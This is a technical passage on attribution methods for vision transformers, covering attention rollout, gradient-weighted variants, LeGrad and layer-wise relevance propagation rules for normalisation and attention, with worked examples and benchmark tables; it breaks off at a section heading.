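Take a class token and two patches. In block 1, all three tokens take 0.2 from the class token, 0.6 from patch 1 and 0.2 from patch 2. In block 2, the class token takes 0.2 from itself, 0.2 from patch 1 and 0.6 from patch 2. With the skip connections included, the matrix of block 1 and the class token's row in block 2 are

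$$\hat A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat a_2 = (0.6,\;0.1,\;0.3)$$

Patch 1 can reach the class token through any of the three tokens in between, so its rollout is

$$0.6\cdot0.3 + 0.1\cdot0.8 + 0.3\cdot0.3 = 0.35$$

Patch 2 gets 0.25, and the class token's own starting value gets 0.40. Attention in the last block alone would have given patch 2 three times the weight of patch 1. Rollout reverses the order because block 1 had already mixed patch 1's content into the other tokens.

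The three numbers add up to one for any image and any score because rollout conserves a unit of attention. The 0.35 therefore does not mean that patch 1 accounts for 35% of the score.

Attention flow, from the same paper, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between the class token and each input token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, patch 1 gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 and patch 2 gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. Abnar and Zuidema found flow somewhat more reliable than rollout, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. By their formulas, flow in a ViT-B/16 would take about 466,000 times as much computation as rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* left flow out of its experiments because of the computation it requires.

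Rollout does well on ordinary ViTs for a method that needs so little compute. The same paper reports a deletion test on ImageNet photographs that measured the area under a ViT-Base model's accuracy curve, where lower is better. Rollout scored 20.1 and last-block attention 24.0. Grad-CAM, which weights the features of one deep layer by their gradients, scored 34.1, and an LRP pass that kept only positive contributions scored 41.9. The LRP pass went backward through every layer, but its rules did not suit a transformer, and it ranked the pixels much worse than rollout, which ignores most of the network.

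*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) separated the benefit of reading attention weights from the benefit of following them through all 12 blocks of a small ViT. On a measure where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, last-block attention 0.367 and full rollout 0.211, so the two steps helped by similar amounts. On MVTec, another collection of industrial images, rollout again beat last-block attention, but RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, beat both.

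### Making the map depend on the class

The rollout formula does not contain the class score, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Reversing the sign of every classifier weight for a class would turn all evidence for that class into evidence against it, but the rollout map would not change. The supplement to *LeGrad* gives rollout a score of 0 for sensitivity to the target class on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures.

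*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* addressed this by weighting each attention entry according to the class. It first sends relevance backward from the class to obtain a relevance matrix $R_\ell$ for the attention weights of each block. It multiplies this matrix, entry by entry, by the gradient $\nabla A_\ell$ of the class score with respect to the same weights, keeps the positive part and averages over the heads:

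$$\bar A_\ell = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell)^+\big], \qquad \text{map} = \bar A_L\cdots\bar A_1$$

The backward pass rescales the relevance assigned to the two factors of a matrix product so that it sums to the relevance the product received, rather than double that amount. The finished map still doesn't conserve the score, because the method then multiplies the relevance by a gradient, discards negative entries and adds the identity matrix.

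This method scored 17.0 on the deletion test, against 20.1 for rollout. Using only the last block gave 18.0, so most of the improvement came from weighting the entries rather than from multiplying the blocks together. Using the raw attention weights in place of the gradient gave 18.2.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped the relevance pass and used the attention weights themselves. In this method, which later papers call GAE, the map starts as $M = I$ and each block updates it:

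$$\bar A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell \odot A_\ell)^+\big], \qquad M \leftarrow M + \bar A_\ell\,M$$

The product of gradient and attention has a clear meaning. A head's output is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, so the slope of the score with respect to one attention weight is the value vector times the slope with respect to the output. Therefore

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}} = (A_{ij}\,v_j)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}} = o_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i} = R(o_i)$$

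Each entry is the relevance that token $j$ passes to output $i$ along the value path, and the entries add up to the output's full relevance. GAE therefore includes the value vectors that rollout omits. In the earlier example of a head with query 1, it gives the first token 0.881 · 2 = 1.76, which is the whole score.

The later steps spoil this. GAE removes negative entries in each head before averaging, so a patch that contributes +3 through one of two heads and −3 through the other gets 1.5 instead of 0. The update also adds $\bar A_\ell$, which has the units of the score, to an identity matrix, which has no units. Multiplying all the class scores by ten would therefore leave the predicted class unchanged but give paths through several blocks more weight relative to direct ones, which could change the order of the patches. When the entries of $\bar A_\ell$ are small, as Chefer and colleagues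 say they typically are, the product over blocks is close to a simple sum.

The gradient also brings back the problem that following attention was meant to avoid. To reach a block's attention weights, it must pass backward through the final normalisation and every later block, including their operator variation.

### Gradients without the attention weights

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, went further and left out the attention weights as well. For each block, they average the tokens, apply the model's classifier to the average and call the resulting class score $s_\ell$. The relevance of patch $j$ is then

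$$E_j = \frac1L\sum_\ell \frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h,i}\left(\frac{\partial s_\ell}{\partial A^{h}_{\ell,ij}}\right)^{+}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $n$ the number of patches. The method averages over the blocks instead of multiplying them, and since each $s_\ell$ comes from the tokens of its own block, no gradient has to travel back through later blocks. On ViT-B/16 the code ran at 96 images a second, against 21 for GAE.

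But the slope with respect to an attention weight does not depend on the size of that weight. In the two-token head, the slope for the first token is 2 whether the query is 1 or −1, while the token's contribution falls from 1.76 to 0.24. The slope measures how extra attention to the patch would change the score. It also describes a change in one weight alone, which a softmax does not allow. And the model never outputs $s_\ell$, except perhaps in the last block, so the map cannot divide the actual score among the patches.

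LeGrad still does best on deletion. Its supplement compares the methods on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, using maps for the predicted class. The numbers are areas under the accuracy curve. A random order should give about the same area in both columns, so a large gap between them suggests a useful ranking.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
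|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.9 | 43.2 |
| Last-block attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Relevance and gradient (Chefer and colleagues, 2020) | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| GAE | 17.3 | 54.7 |
| LeGrad | 15.2 | 54.7 |

GAE omits the relevance pass and does about as well as its predecessor. Bousselham and colleagues disabled parts of LeGrad one at a time in a larger model, ViT-L/14. They measured the area under the curve when the most relevant pixels are removed first, where lower is better. Using only the final score instead of one score per block raised this area from 15.2 to 20.0, and keeping the negative gradients raised it to 16.8.

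Two methods from 2026 are again based on attention weights. *FocusViT*, presented at AISTATS, multiplies attention by class gradients, gives each head its own weight and skips blocks that do not improve the map's faithfulness on validation data. This is a sensible way to tune a heatmap, but it makes a good result on a similar faithfulness test less surprising.

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, put Grad-CAM inside rollout. They rescale the Grad-CAM scores of the patches to run from 0 to 1, set the class token to 1 and call the result $d$. Each block's matrix then becomes

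$$\hat T_{ij} = (W_{ij} + I_{ij})\,d_i\,d_j, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\hat T_{ij}}{\sum_k \hat T_{ik}}$$

The design is meant to favour connections in which both tokens matter to the class. But $d_i$ appears in every entry of row $i$, so it cancels when the row is normalised. Jo and colleagues point this out, after a version without $d_i$ produced identical results. The method therefore reduces to a rollout that weights each source token according to Grad-CAM.

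Unlike rollout's maps, these depend on the class. Jo and colleagues compared the maps for the predicted class and its strongest rival on a scale where 0 means the same ranking. On ViT-B, rollout scored 0.000, their method 0.259 and plain Grad-CAM 0.262, so Grad-CAM probably supplies all of the class sensitivity. The attention part seems to help select patches that preserve the model's confidence. With only the top tenth of patches visible, the model kept 63% of its confidence with their method, 57% with Grad-CAM and 27% with rollout. Multiplying an ordinary rollout map by $d$ once at the end also gave 63%. There is therefore little sign that changing every block's matrix selects patches more sufficient for the prediction than this single multiplication does.

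### When rollout ranks patches badly

Ali and colleagues also ran their test on attention methods, adding the most relevant parts back first; higher scores are better. The results below cover MNIST, SST-2 and BACE, a set of molecules that may inhibit an enzyme.

| Order from | MNIST | SST-2 | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.324 | 0.664 | 0.624 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.862 | 0.712 | 0.620 |
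| Rollout | 0.358 | 0.713 | 0.653 |
| GAE | 0.426 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.942 | 0.847 | 0.646 |
| CP-LRP | 0.948 | 0.908 | 0.707 |

On MNIST, rollout was barely better than a random order. In a second test, Ali and colleagues first removed the superpixels ranked least relevant and measured how far the outputs moved from their original values. The error was 115.2 for rollout and 69.8 for a random order, so the superpixels rollout ranked lowest mattered more than average. In the example maps, rollout put much of its weight on the empty background around the digit, which may explain this result.

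Last-layer attention scored 0.862, so the attention weights in this model were of some use. The problem arose when rollout multiplied them across layers. The model was a Graphormer working on superpixels, so the result may be weak evidence about a ViT on photographs. On BACE, rollout did slightly better than Gradient×Input.

However, a similar failure occurs in a real ViT. Bousselham and colleagues ran their deletion test on four sizes of OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images. In the smallest, ViT-B/16, rollout scored 23.0 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 44.4 when the least relevant were removed first, a clear gap in the right direction. In the largest, ViT-bigG/14, the scores were 48.7 and 38.4, so accuracy fell faster when the pixels that rollout ranked least relevant were removed first. Last-block attention kept the right order in that model, with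 scores of 31.3 and 56.6, and it beat rollout in the three smaller models too. Multiplying across blocks improved the map for the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet but made it worse for the one trained on captions, so it does not always help.

### Attention to tokens in the background

One likely source of error is a small group of tokens that attract attention without showing anything of interest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that trained ViTs produce tokens whose feature vectors have unusually large norms (lengths), mostly in background areas with little information. The models reuse these positions for internal computation. Adding a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input gives the model somewhere else to do this computation and makes the attention maps much smoother.

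*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large norms to particular neurons and removed them by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining the model. Researchers looking for high-norm tokens need a cutoff that does not assume in advance that a model has them or lacks them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, so every model has some, and then compares how similar the outliers and the other tokens are.

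High-norm tokens break an assumption behind rollout, which treats a token as a mixture of patches and credits at least half of each block's output to the token's own position. If the model overwrites the token for a patch of sky with information about the whole picture, attention to that token may help the prediction, but the heatmap will place much of the credit on the sky.

GAE multiplies by the attention weights, so its maps show some of these spots, as Bousselham and colleagues observed. LeGrad avoids many of them because the slopes at register tokens are close to zero even though the attention weights are high. However, in SigLIP, an image-text model that forms its output with a separate attention layer, every method they tested, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. They suppressed these regions by making a map for the empty prompt "a photo of"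 and blanking its brightest areas in the other maps.

None of these maps has detail finer than a patch. A ViT-B/16 map has 196 values for an image of 50,176 pixels, and the smooth heatmaps in papers come from interpolating between them. If a patch contains both a dog's ear and the fence behind it, the map cannot show which of them the evidence came from. Patch size also limits how well a map can trace an object's outline.

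### Putting the value vectors and normalisation back

Rollout assumes that a large attention weight means a large contribution, but the weight is only one factor in the product. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure the length of what a token actually sends:

$$\big\| A_{ij}\, v_j W_O \big\|$$

Here $W_O$ is the head's part of the linear layer that combines the heads. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 then counts for less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5.

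They tested this on BERT, a language model whose heads often give most of their attention to the separator between two passages. The vectors that those weights multiply were small. Across nearly 35 million cases, the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT seems to put attention on the separator when a head has nothing to add. The near-zero slopes at register tokens in ViTs fit the same explanation, since a slope is small when the value vector contributes little to the class score.

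Rollout's fixed weight of one half for the skip connection is another weak point. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes rollout as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification, and this weight is a good example. A 2021 follow-up by Kobayashi's group found that BERT's token representations retain far more of their own content than they take in from other tokens. If the skip connection in the three-token example had a weight of nine tenths instead of one half, patch 1's score would fall from 0.35 to 0.078 and patch 2's from 0.25 to 0.074, narrowing patch 1's lead.

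In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) rebuilt rollout for BERT with measured vector lengths, actual skip connections and layer normalisation. They compared each version with the lengths of the Gradient×Input vectors. On SST-2, the rank correlation was −0.24 for standard rollout, 0.48 with vector lengths and rollout's fixed weight of one half for the skip connection, and 0.73 with vector lengths and the actual skip connection. Adding only one of the two normalisations in each layer lowered the correlation to −0.21, much worse than adding neither, while adding both raised it to 0.77.

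Gradient×Input is a doubtful standard because of how normalisation affects it. BERT normalises after each skip connection, unlike a pre-norm ViT, so GlobEnc's exact method does not carry over. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) makes a related correction for ViTs by combining the attention weights with changes in each token's length and direction. Lengths don't cancel the way sums do, but a length by itself is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. GlobEnc also leaves out the direct effect of the MLP, because the MLP's activation function prevents an exact split among the source tokens.

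To include normalisation at all, Modarressi and colleagues had to decide how to divide a normalised token among its sources. If the token is a sum of vectors $u_j$, one from each source, they assign to source $j$

$$\frac{u_j - \mathrm{mean}(u_j)}{\sigma} \odot s$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the whole token and $s$ the learned scale. Suppose that the earlier token (1, 2, 6) consists of (1, 2, 0) from one patch and (0, 0, 6) from another. With the scale set to 1, their shares of the third normalised feature are −1/2.160 = −0.46 and 4/2.160 = 1.85. These add up to the full 1.39, where Gradient×Input gave a total of zero. The split works because it treats $\sigma$ as a constant, even though both patches helped to determine it.

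## Holding normalisation statistics fixed

Modarressi and colleagues could divide a normalised token among its sources because they treated the standard deviation as a constant. Relevance propagation can do the same in the backward pass. The forward pass still computes the standard deviation as usual, so the prediction stays the same, but the derivative loses the term that cancelled the relevance. CP-LRP and AttnLRP both make this change at layer normalisation, although they handle attention differently.

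Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean. Different ways of treating that step give different relevance to the same features, and papers use the name "identity rule" for more than one of them.

### What to do with the mean

Ali and colleagues detach the denominator $r$ and leave the mean alone. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, in which output $j$ takes its own feature with weight $1 - 1/D$ and every other feature with weight $-1/D$. The whole layer then becomes a linear layer, and ordinary proportional sharing applies. Write $g_j$ for the slope of the score with respect to the normalised feature $y_j$, and $\bar g$ for the average of these slopes over the token's features. The relevance is

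$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{i=j} - \frac1D)}{x_j - \mu}\,R(y_j) = \frac{x_i\,(g_i - \bar g)}{r}$$

This is the linear rule. An identity rule for the whole layer would instead hand each output's relevance to the feature in the same position:

$$R(x_i) = R(y_i) = \frac{(x_i - \mu)\,g_i}{r}$$

One could also detach the mean along with the denominator, which turns the mean into a bias. Achtibat and colleagues describe another treatment, from a 2021 machine translation paper by Voita and colleagues. This treatment keeps the ordinary derivative and spreads any missing relevance equally over the inputs.

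For the token (1, 2, 6), with the third normalised feature as the score, the four treatments give the following relevance.

| Treatment | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_3 = 6$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule (denominator detached) | −0.154 | −0.309 | 1.852 | 1.389 |
| Identity rule for the whole layer | 0 | 0 | 1.389 | 1.389 |
| Mean and denominator detached | 0 | 0 | 2.777 | 2.777 |
| Ordinary derivative, missing part spread equally | 0.507 | 0.353 | 0.529 | 1.389 |

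The score is 1.389, and conservation rules out only the version that detaches both statistics, because it turns the mean into a bias whose relevance of −1.389 goes to no feature. The other three versions satisfy conservation, but the last is clearly poor because it gives the first feature almost as much credit as the third, even though the score is high because the third is so large.

The linear rule gives negative numbers to inputs that lower the score by raising the mean. For example, setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the mean from 3 to 2.667 and, with the denominator fixed, raise the score by 0.154. The identity rule leaves out this effect.

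Numerical stability is another reason to prefer the linear rule. In the token (0, 3, 6), the first feature is zero but its normalised value is −1.22, so the identity rule can give relevance to an input whose value is zero. The preceding layer then has to divide that relevance by zero. Achtibat and colleagues warn about this problem for any function that turns a zero input into a non-zero output. The linear rule avoids it by multiplying by $x_i$.

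In a ViT, the choice of rule doesn't immediately affect the heatmap, because layer normalisation works within one token and both rules preserve the token's total relevance. The rules divide that total differently among the 768 features. This matters earlier in the network, where skip connections and linear layers redistribute each feature's relevance separately. For feature $i$, the rules differ by $(\mu g_i - x_i\bar g)/r$, so they nearly agree when the token's mean $\mu$ and the average slope $\bar g$ are both close to zero.

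### Which rule the software applies

In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues apply the identity rule only to the division by $r$ and use the epsilon rule for subtracting the mean. In their appendix, they describe the result as similar to the treatment by Ali and colleagues. Nishankar and colleagues describe AttnLRP as having an identity rule for layer normalisation, which could be mistaken for the rule in the second row of the table.

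The two descriptions agree except for the tiny stabiliser. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, can implement an identity rule by replacing a function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For the division, the output is $(x_j - \mu)/r$ and the input is $x_j - \mu$, so the ratio is $1/r$. Detaching the denominator also gives a slope of $1/r$.

The code is consistent with this reading. The current version of LXT subtracts the mean normally and stops the gradient only at the standard deviation. Its documentation labels this example RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, but the code does subtract it. An older version of LXT has an explicit identity function for RMSNorm, for which the two rules are the same because there is no centring. Nishankar and colleagues define their identity rule as detaching the denominator, and Mehri and colleagues detach the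 same quantity in LibraGrad.

All of these methods therefore use the linear rule on a full layer normalisation. When CP-LRP and AttnLRP produce different maps for the same ViT, the difference comes from their rules for attention or for other layers.

Achtibat and colleagues also derive their rule, but the derivation is less persuasive than the rule itself. They approximate the division with a straight line through zero, assuming for simplicity that the features have mean zero. At zero, each output depends only on its own input, with slope $1/\sqrt\delta$, which is 1,000 for a typical $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$. For the centred value 3 in the example, the straight line gives 3,000, while the actual output is 1.389. They assign the remainder to the same feature, which gives the identity rule. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how they assign the remainder, and hardly at all on the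 approximation.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* makes a weaker claim for this step, listing the constant standard deviation among the simplifying assumptions a method needs to divide up the score.

### How much this step improves the ranking

Ali and colleagues tested the two detachments separately. The scores come from the same test as before, which adds the most relevant parts back first, and higher scores are better. The table shows five of their nine datasets, including IMDB (film reviews) and a set of tweets labelled by emotion.

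| Dataset | Gradient×Input | Attention detached | Normalisation detached | Both detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

On all nine datasets, detaching normalisation alone worked better than detaching attention alone, and it produced at least 79% of the gain from detaching both. On SST-2 it produced 0.060 of the 0.061 gain. Detaching attention alone slightly lowered the score on IMDB and BACE.

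Detaching attention mattered more in the other test, which removes the least relevant parts first. On SST-2, the error in the model's outputs was 2.10 for Gradient×Input, 1.78 with normalisation detached and 1.56 with both detached, so attention accounted for about two fifths of the improvement. Detaching both also leaves less to compute in the backward pass, so an explanation on SST-2 took 0.012 seconds, against 0.017 for Gradient×Input.

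The text models were based on BERT, and the models for molecules and digits were two-layer Graphormers, so none of them was a ViT. A pre-norm ViT's skip connections bypass its normalisations, unlike BERT's, so the gain in a ViT may differ in size from the gain on text.

Mehri and colleagues ran the closest test on a vision transformer, using EVA2-S, and normalisation again looks like the step to fix first. Detaching normalisation alone raised the deletion score by 4.0 points, while detaching attention alone lowered it. With normalisation already detached, detaching attention raised the score by another 6.5 points.

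LibraGrad's results on ViT-B are more mixed, and they don't show the effect of normalisation alone, because LibraGrad also changes attention and GELU. On ImageNet, the full correction raised Gradient×Input's score on the deletion test from 34.4 to 38.6, where a random order scored 26.5. On MURA, a set of X-ray images, it lowered the score from 25.5 to 21.6. FullGrad+, which sums relevance from every layer and includes the biases, improved much more, from 44.2 to 63.1 on ImageNet and from 32.8 to 43.2 on MURA. Correct sums in each layer seem to help most when a method also uses the relevance at intermediate layers.

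Mehri and colleagues also report that LibraGrad helps on MLP-Mixer, an image classifier that mixes patches without attention. There are no attention weights to detach in that model, so the benefit must come from normalisation, the activation functions or both.

### Four operation types for hierarchical transformers

Many newer vision transformers have normalisations and other operations that a plain ViT lacks. Swin limits attention to local windows, which it shifts between blocks. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which needs less computation, and MaxViT alternates between local and global attention. Writing new backward rules for each of these hierarchical models would take a lot of work.

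In HiLRP (September 2026), Nishankar and colleagues instead sort the operations into four types and give each type one rule.

| Operation | Examples | Backward rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections; pooling | Share relevance in proportion to contributions, with the gamma rule |
| Bilinear mixing | Query times key; attention weights times values | Detach one factor and send all relevance through the other |
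| Normalisation or gating | Layer normalisation; softmax; the denominator of linear attention | Detach the denominator or the gate |
| Reindexing | Splitting heads; cutting the grid into windows; shifting | None, because each value only moves to a new place |

A chain of steps conserves relevance if every step does. Mehri and colleagues proved a similar result for gradient methods in 2024, including for sums of branches, so the new part is mainly the sorting of operations. This sorting covers patch merging, for example, without a special rule. Patch merging joins four neighbouring tokens into one long vector and multiplies it by a weight matrix. The multiplication is a linear map and the joining is reindexing, so relevance passes back through the matrix and each part returns to its original token. A model with another way of mixing tokens, such as the recurrence in state-space models, would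 need a fifth rule.

The table compares the conservation ratios of HiLRP with those of AttnLRP without added rules, on 100 images per model.

| Model | AttnLRP without added rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The zeros come from normalisations that kept their ordinary derivative. Hierarchical models have more places where a single such layer can reduce the total relevance to zero. Merging patches changes the number of tokens and usually the length of each token vector, so a plain skip connection can't carry the old tokens past the merge. If a normalisation at that step keeps its ordinary derivative, the relevance below it sums to zero, and the correctly handled layers further down preserve that sum all the way to the pixels.

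An unpatched normalisation removes relevance, so it does not explain Swin's ratio of 3.08. Giving both factors of a product the full relevance would inflate the sum, but the paper does not trace the excess to a particular layer.

HiLRP avoids the zeros, but its sums are not close to 1 either. Four of the five are below 0.4, and on EfficientViT-B1 the map accounts for only 13% of the score. Nishankar and colleagues limit their guarantee to tokens and attribute the loss at the pixels to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and the first convolutions. They report pixel sums between one sixth and four fifths of the score, but two values in their table are below one sixth. Their gamma formula, as printed, divides by the sum of the adjusted contributions, so it should lose almost nothing. Biases may explain part of the loss.

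The choice of $\gamma$ matters too. Conservation held at every setting tested on Swin and PVT, but on EfficientViT-B2 relevance inflated sharply as $\gamma$ approached zero. I therefore read the HiLRP column as evidence that the sums no longer collapse, not as a precise division of the score among pixels.

### Finding a normalisation that escaped its rule

Attribution code can miss a normalisation because of an ordinary software problem. Such code often "patches" a model by replacing the forward function of a class of layers. The pretrained models in this study come from timm, a library of vision models that defines its own variants of the standard normalisation classes. Some variants have their own forward function, so a patch to the parent class doesn't affect them.

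Checking the model's predictions can't reveal a failed patch, because detaching a denominator leaves the forward pass unchanged. Nishankar and colleagues therefore patch each concrete class separately and run an audit that stops the program if any normalisation based on input statistics runs without its patch. They also record the sum of relevance at every stage, which shows where relevance starts to be lost.

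Normalisation in the score itself also needs to be held fixed. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares an image and a caption by cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of both vectors. Doubling the image vector leaves the similarity unchanged, so the relevance of that vector sums to zero unless the code also detaches this denominator, as HiLRP does.

Attribution for MobileViT-v2 remains unsolved. One of its normalisation layers computes statistics over the whole spatial map, so subtracting the mean makes every location depend on every other. Suppose that 1, 2 and 6 are the values at three locations in an image instead of three features of one token. The linear rule gives these locations relevances of −0.154, −0.309 and 1.852, and the identity rule gives 0, 0 and 1.389. The choice of rule therefore changes the heatmap directly, and the linear rule spreads relevance over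 the image.

Nishankar and colleagues tried detaching the spatial mean but dropped the idea because localisation got worse and conservation did not improve. They call this analogous to their layer normalisation rule, but that rule detaches only the denominator. The toy example suggests that conservation did not improve because a detached mean becomes a bias with its own share of the score, so the relevance of the locations no longer sums to the full score.

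### What a fixed denominator leaves out

The main objection to detaching the standard deviation is that doing so hides a real influence. A strong feature increases the standard deviation and so shrinks all the token's other features.

Suppose the class token has four features and is the sum of (−1, 1, 0, 0) from patch A and (0, 0, −3, 3) from patch B. The score is the second normalised feature. The standard deviation is $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.236$, so the score is 0.447. Without patch B, the standard deviation would be 0.707 and the score 1.414. Patch B therefore cuts the score by more than two thirds, but with the denominator detached, patch A receives the full 0.447 and patch B receives zero.

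Gradient×Input captures the suppression in this case. It assigns 0.402 to patch A and −0.402 to patch B, so patch B has the right sign, although the sum is necessarily zero. Detaching the denominator corrects the total by discarding the information about suppression.

Trained language models seem to use the denominator in this way. GPT-2 has neurons that regulate how confident the model is. They apparently do this by writing into directions that barely affect the output layer, so they act mostly through the final normalisation. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removing these neurons changes the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, about ten times as much as it changes the loss, though the effect was much smaller in the largest models. A method with a fixed denominator would give such neurons almost no relevance.

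One reply is that the denominator in a ViT's final normalisation scales all differences between class scores by the same factor, apart from the contribution of fixed biases. Patch B makes the model less confident but does not favour "horse" over "cow". It is therefore reasonable to leave out patch B's effect on the scale when explaining why the model chose one class over another. This reply is weaker for the normalisations inside the blocks, because their outputs go into a softmax or a GELU, where a change of scale can do more than rescale the result.

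Another reply is that models may not need a variable denominator. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* notes that the standard deviation doesn't vary much between samples, so a fixed number might replace it. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extends this to every GPT-2 model, removing all the normalisation layers by fine-tuning. The loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03.

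This makes a constant denominator a more plausible approximation, but the models needed fine-tuning to adjust, so the result concerns a modified network, while an attribution map is supposed to describe the original one. The evidence also comes from language models, and a ViT in which a few patches have a large effect on the class token's standard deviation could behave differently.

A rule can conserve the total while keeping the denominator's influence. The numerator's contributions add up to the score and the denominator's add up to minus the score, so counting the numerator twice and the denominator once conserves the total. In the example, this gives patch A 0.85 and patch B −0.40, which add up to 0.447 and show the suppression. The drawback is similar to that of the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, since doubling the numerator also doubles any large contributions that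 cancel each other there.

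## Holding attention weights fixed

Detaching the standard deviation turns layer normalisation into a linear layer. Attention becomes linear in the same way if the backward pass treats the attention weights as constants. Relevance then flows only through the value path, and the covariance surplus from the queries and keys disappears.

### The attention rule in CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues write the rule for a head whose values are the tokens $x_j$ themselves, since the value matrix can count as a separate linear layer. Feature by feature, with $A_{ij}$ as the weight that output token $i$ gives to token $j$,

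$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_m A_{im}\,x_m}\,R(o_i)$$

This is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ and with attention weights in place of learned weights. As in any linear layer without a bias, ordinary Gradient×Input returns the same relevance once the weights are detached. The whole of CP-LRP therefore needs two small edits to the model's code:

```
# attention head
A = softmax(Q @ K.T / sqrt(d_h))
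o = detach(A) @ V

# layer normalisation
y = (x - mean(x)) / detach(sqrt(var(x) + delta))

# explanation
relevance = x_in * gradient(score, x_in)
```

With the attention weights held fixed, the first token receives 1.76 and 0.24 in the two example heads with queries 1 and −1, which equal the heads' outputs. Gradient×Input had given the heads 2.60 and −0.60.

Queries and keys receive no relevance because detaching $A$ cuts their only connection to the output. Ali and colleagues describe attention with two input sequences, one supplying the queries and the other the keys and values. In that setting, the query sequence drops out of the explanation. In a ViT, the same tokens supply all three, so every patch stays in the map, but its relevance reflects only its contribution as a value and omits its effect on the attention weights. In the head with query −1, the empty token takes 88% of the attention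 and holds the output down to 0.24, yet it receives no relevance because its value is zero.

### The case for conditioning on one forward pass

With the attention weights fixed at their values for a given image, the head becomes a linear map that reproduces its output for that image exactly. The same holds for layer normalisation. But fixing the weights changes the question to how the content of the patches produced the score, given the weights the model used.

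Under that condition, most of the usual disagreement between attribution methods goes away. For a linear function without a bias, Gradient×Input, leave-one-out with a zero replacement and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give each input the same attribution, its value times its coefficient. The fixed map has none of the interactions between inputs that made leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree on the earlier ReLU neuron. Anyone who objects to the resulting attribution therefore has to object to the conditioning or to the choice of zero as the reference point.

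Attribution methods for ReLU networks already do something similar, since they treat the pattern of active units as fixed even though the image determines it. However, fixing a ReLU's gate removes nothing from the derivative, because the gate has zero slope everywhere except at the switching point. Attention weights vary smoothly with the image, so fixing them removes the entire covariance term. A closer precedent is the LSTM, an older sequence network that multiplies its signals by input-dependent gates. Ali and colleagues note that earlier work on LSTMs gave the gates no relevance, justified this theoretically and found that it worked better than gradient methods.

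Their own results support fixing the attention weights, provided that normalisation is fixed too. When normalisation was already fixed, fixing the attention weights improved scores on both of their tests for all nine datasets, though by at most 0.015 in the test that adds the most relevant parts first. When normalisation was not fixed, it improved scores on each test for only six datasets.

The method also keeps negative relevance, which GAE discards, so the maps for two classes can be subtracted to explain why the model preferred one to the other. Ali and colleagues used this to explain the difference between the positive and negative sentiment scores that DistilBERT, a small language model, gave film reviews. They found no consistent difference between female and male names, but common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the sentiment most strongly towards positive. The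 names at the negative end included "chan" and those of two male politicians. For a photograph, the same subtraction would separate evidence for "horse" over "cow" from evidence that the picture shows some large animal.

### DAVE: one matrix for the whole network

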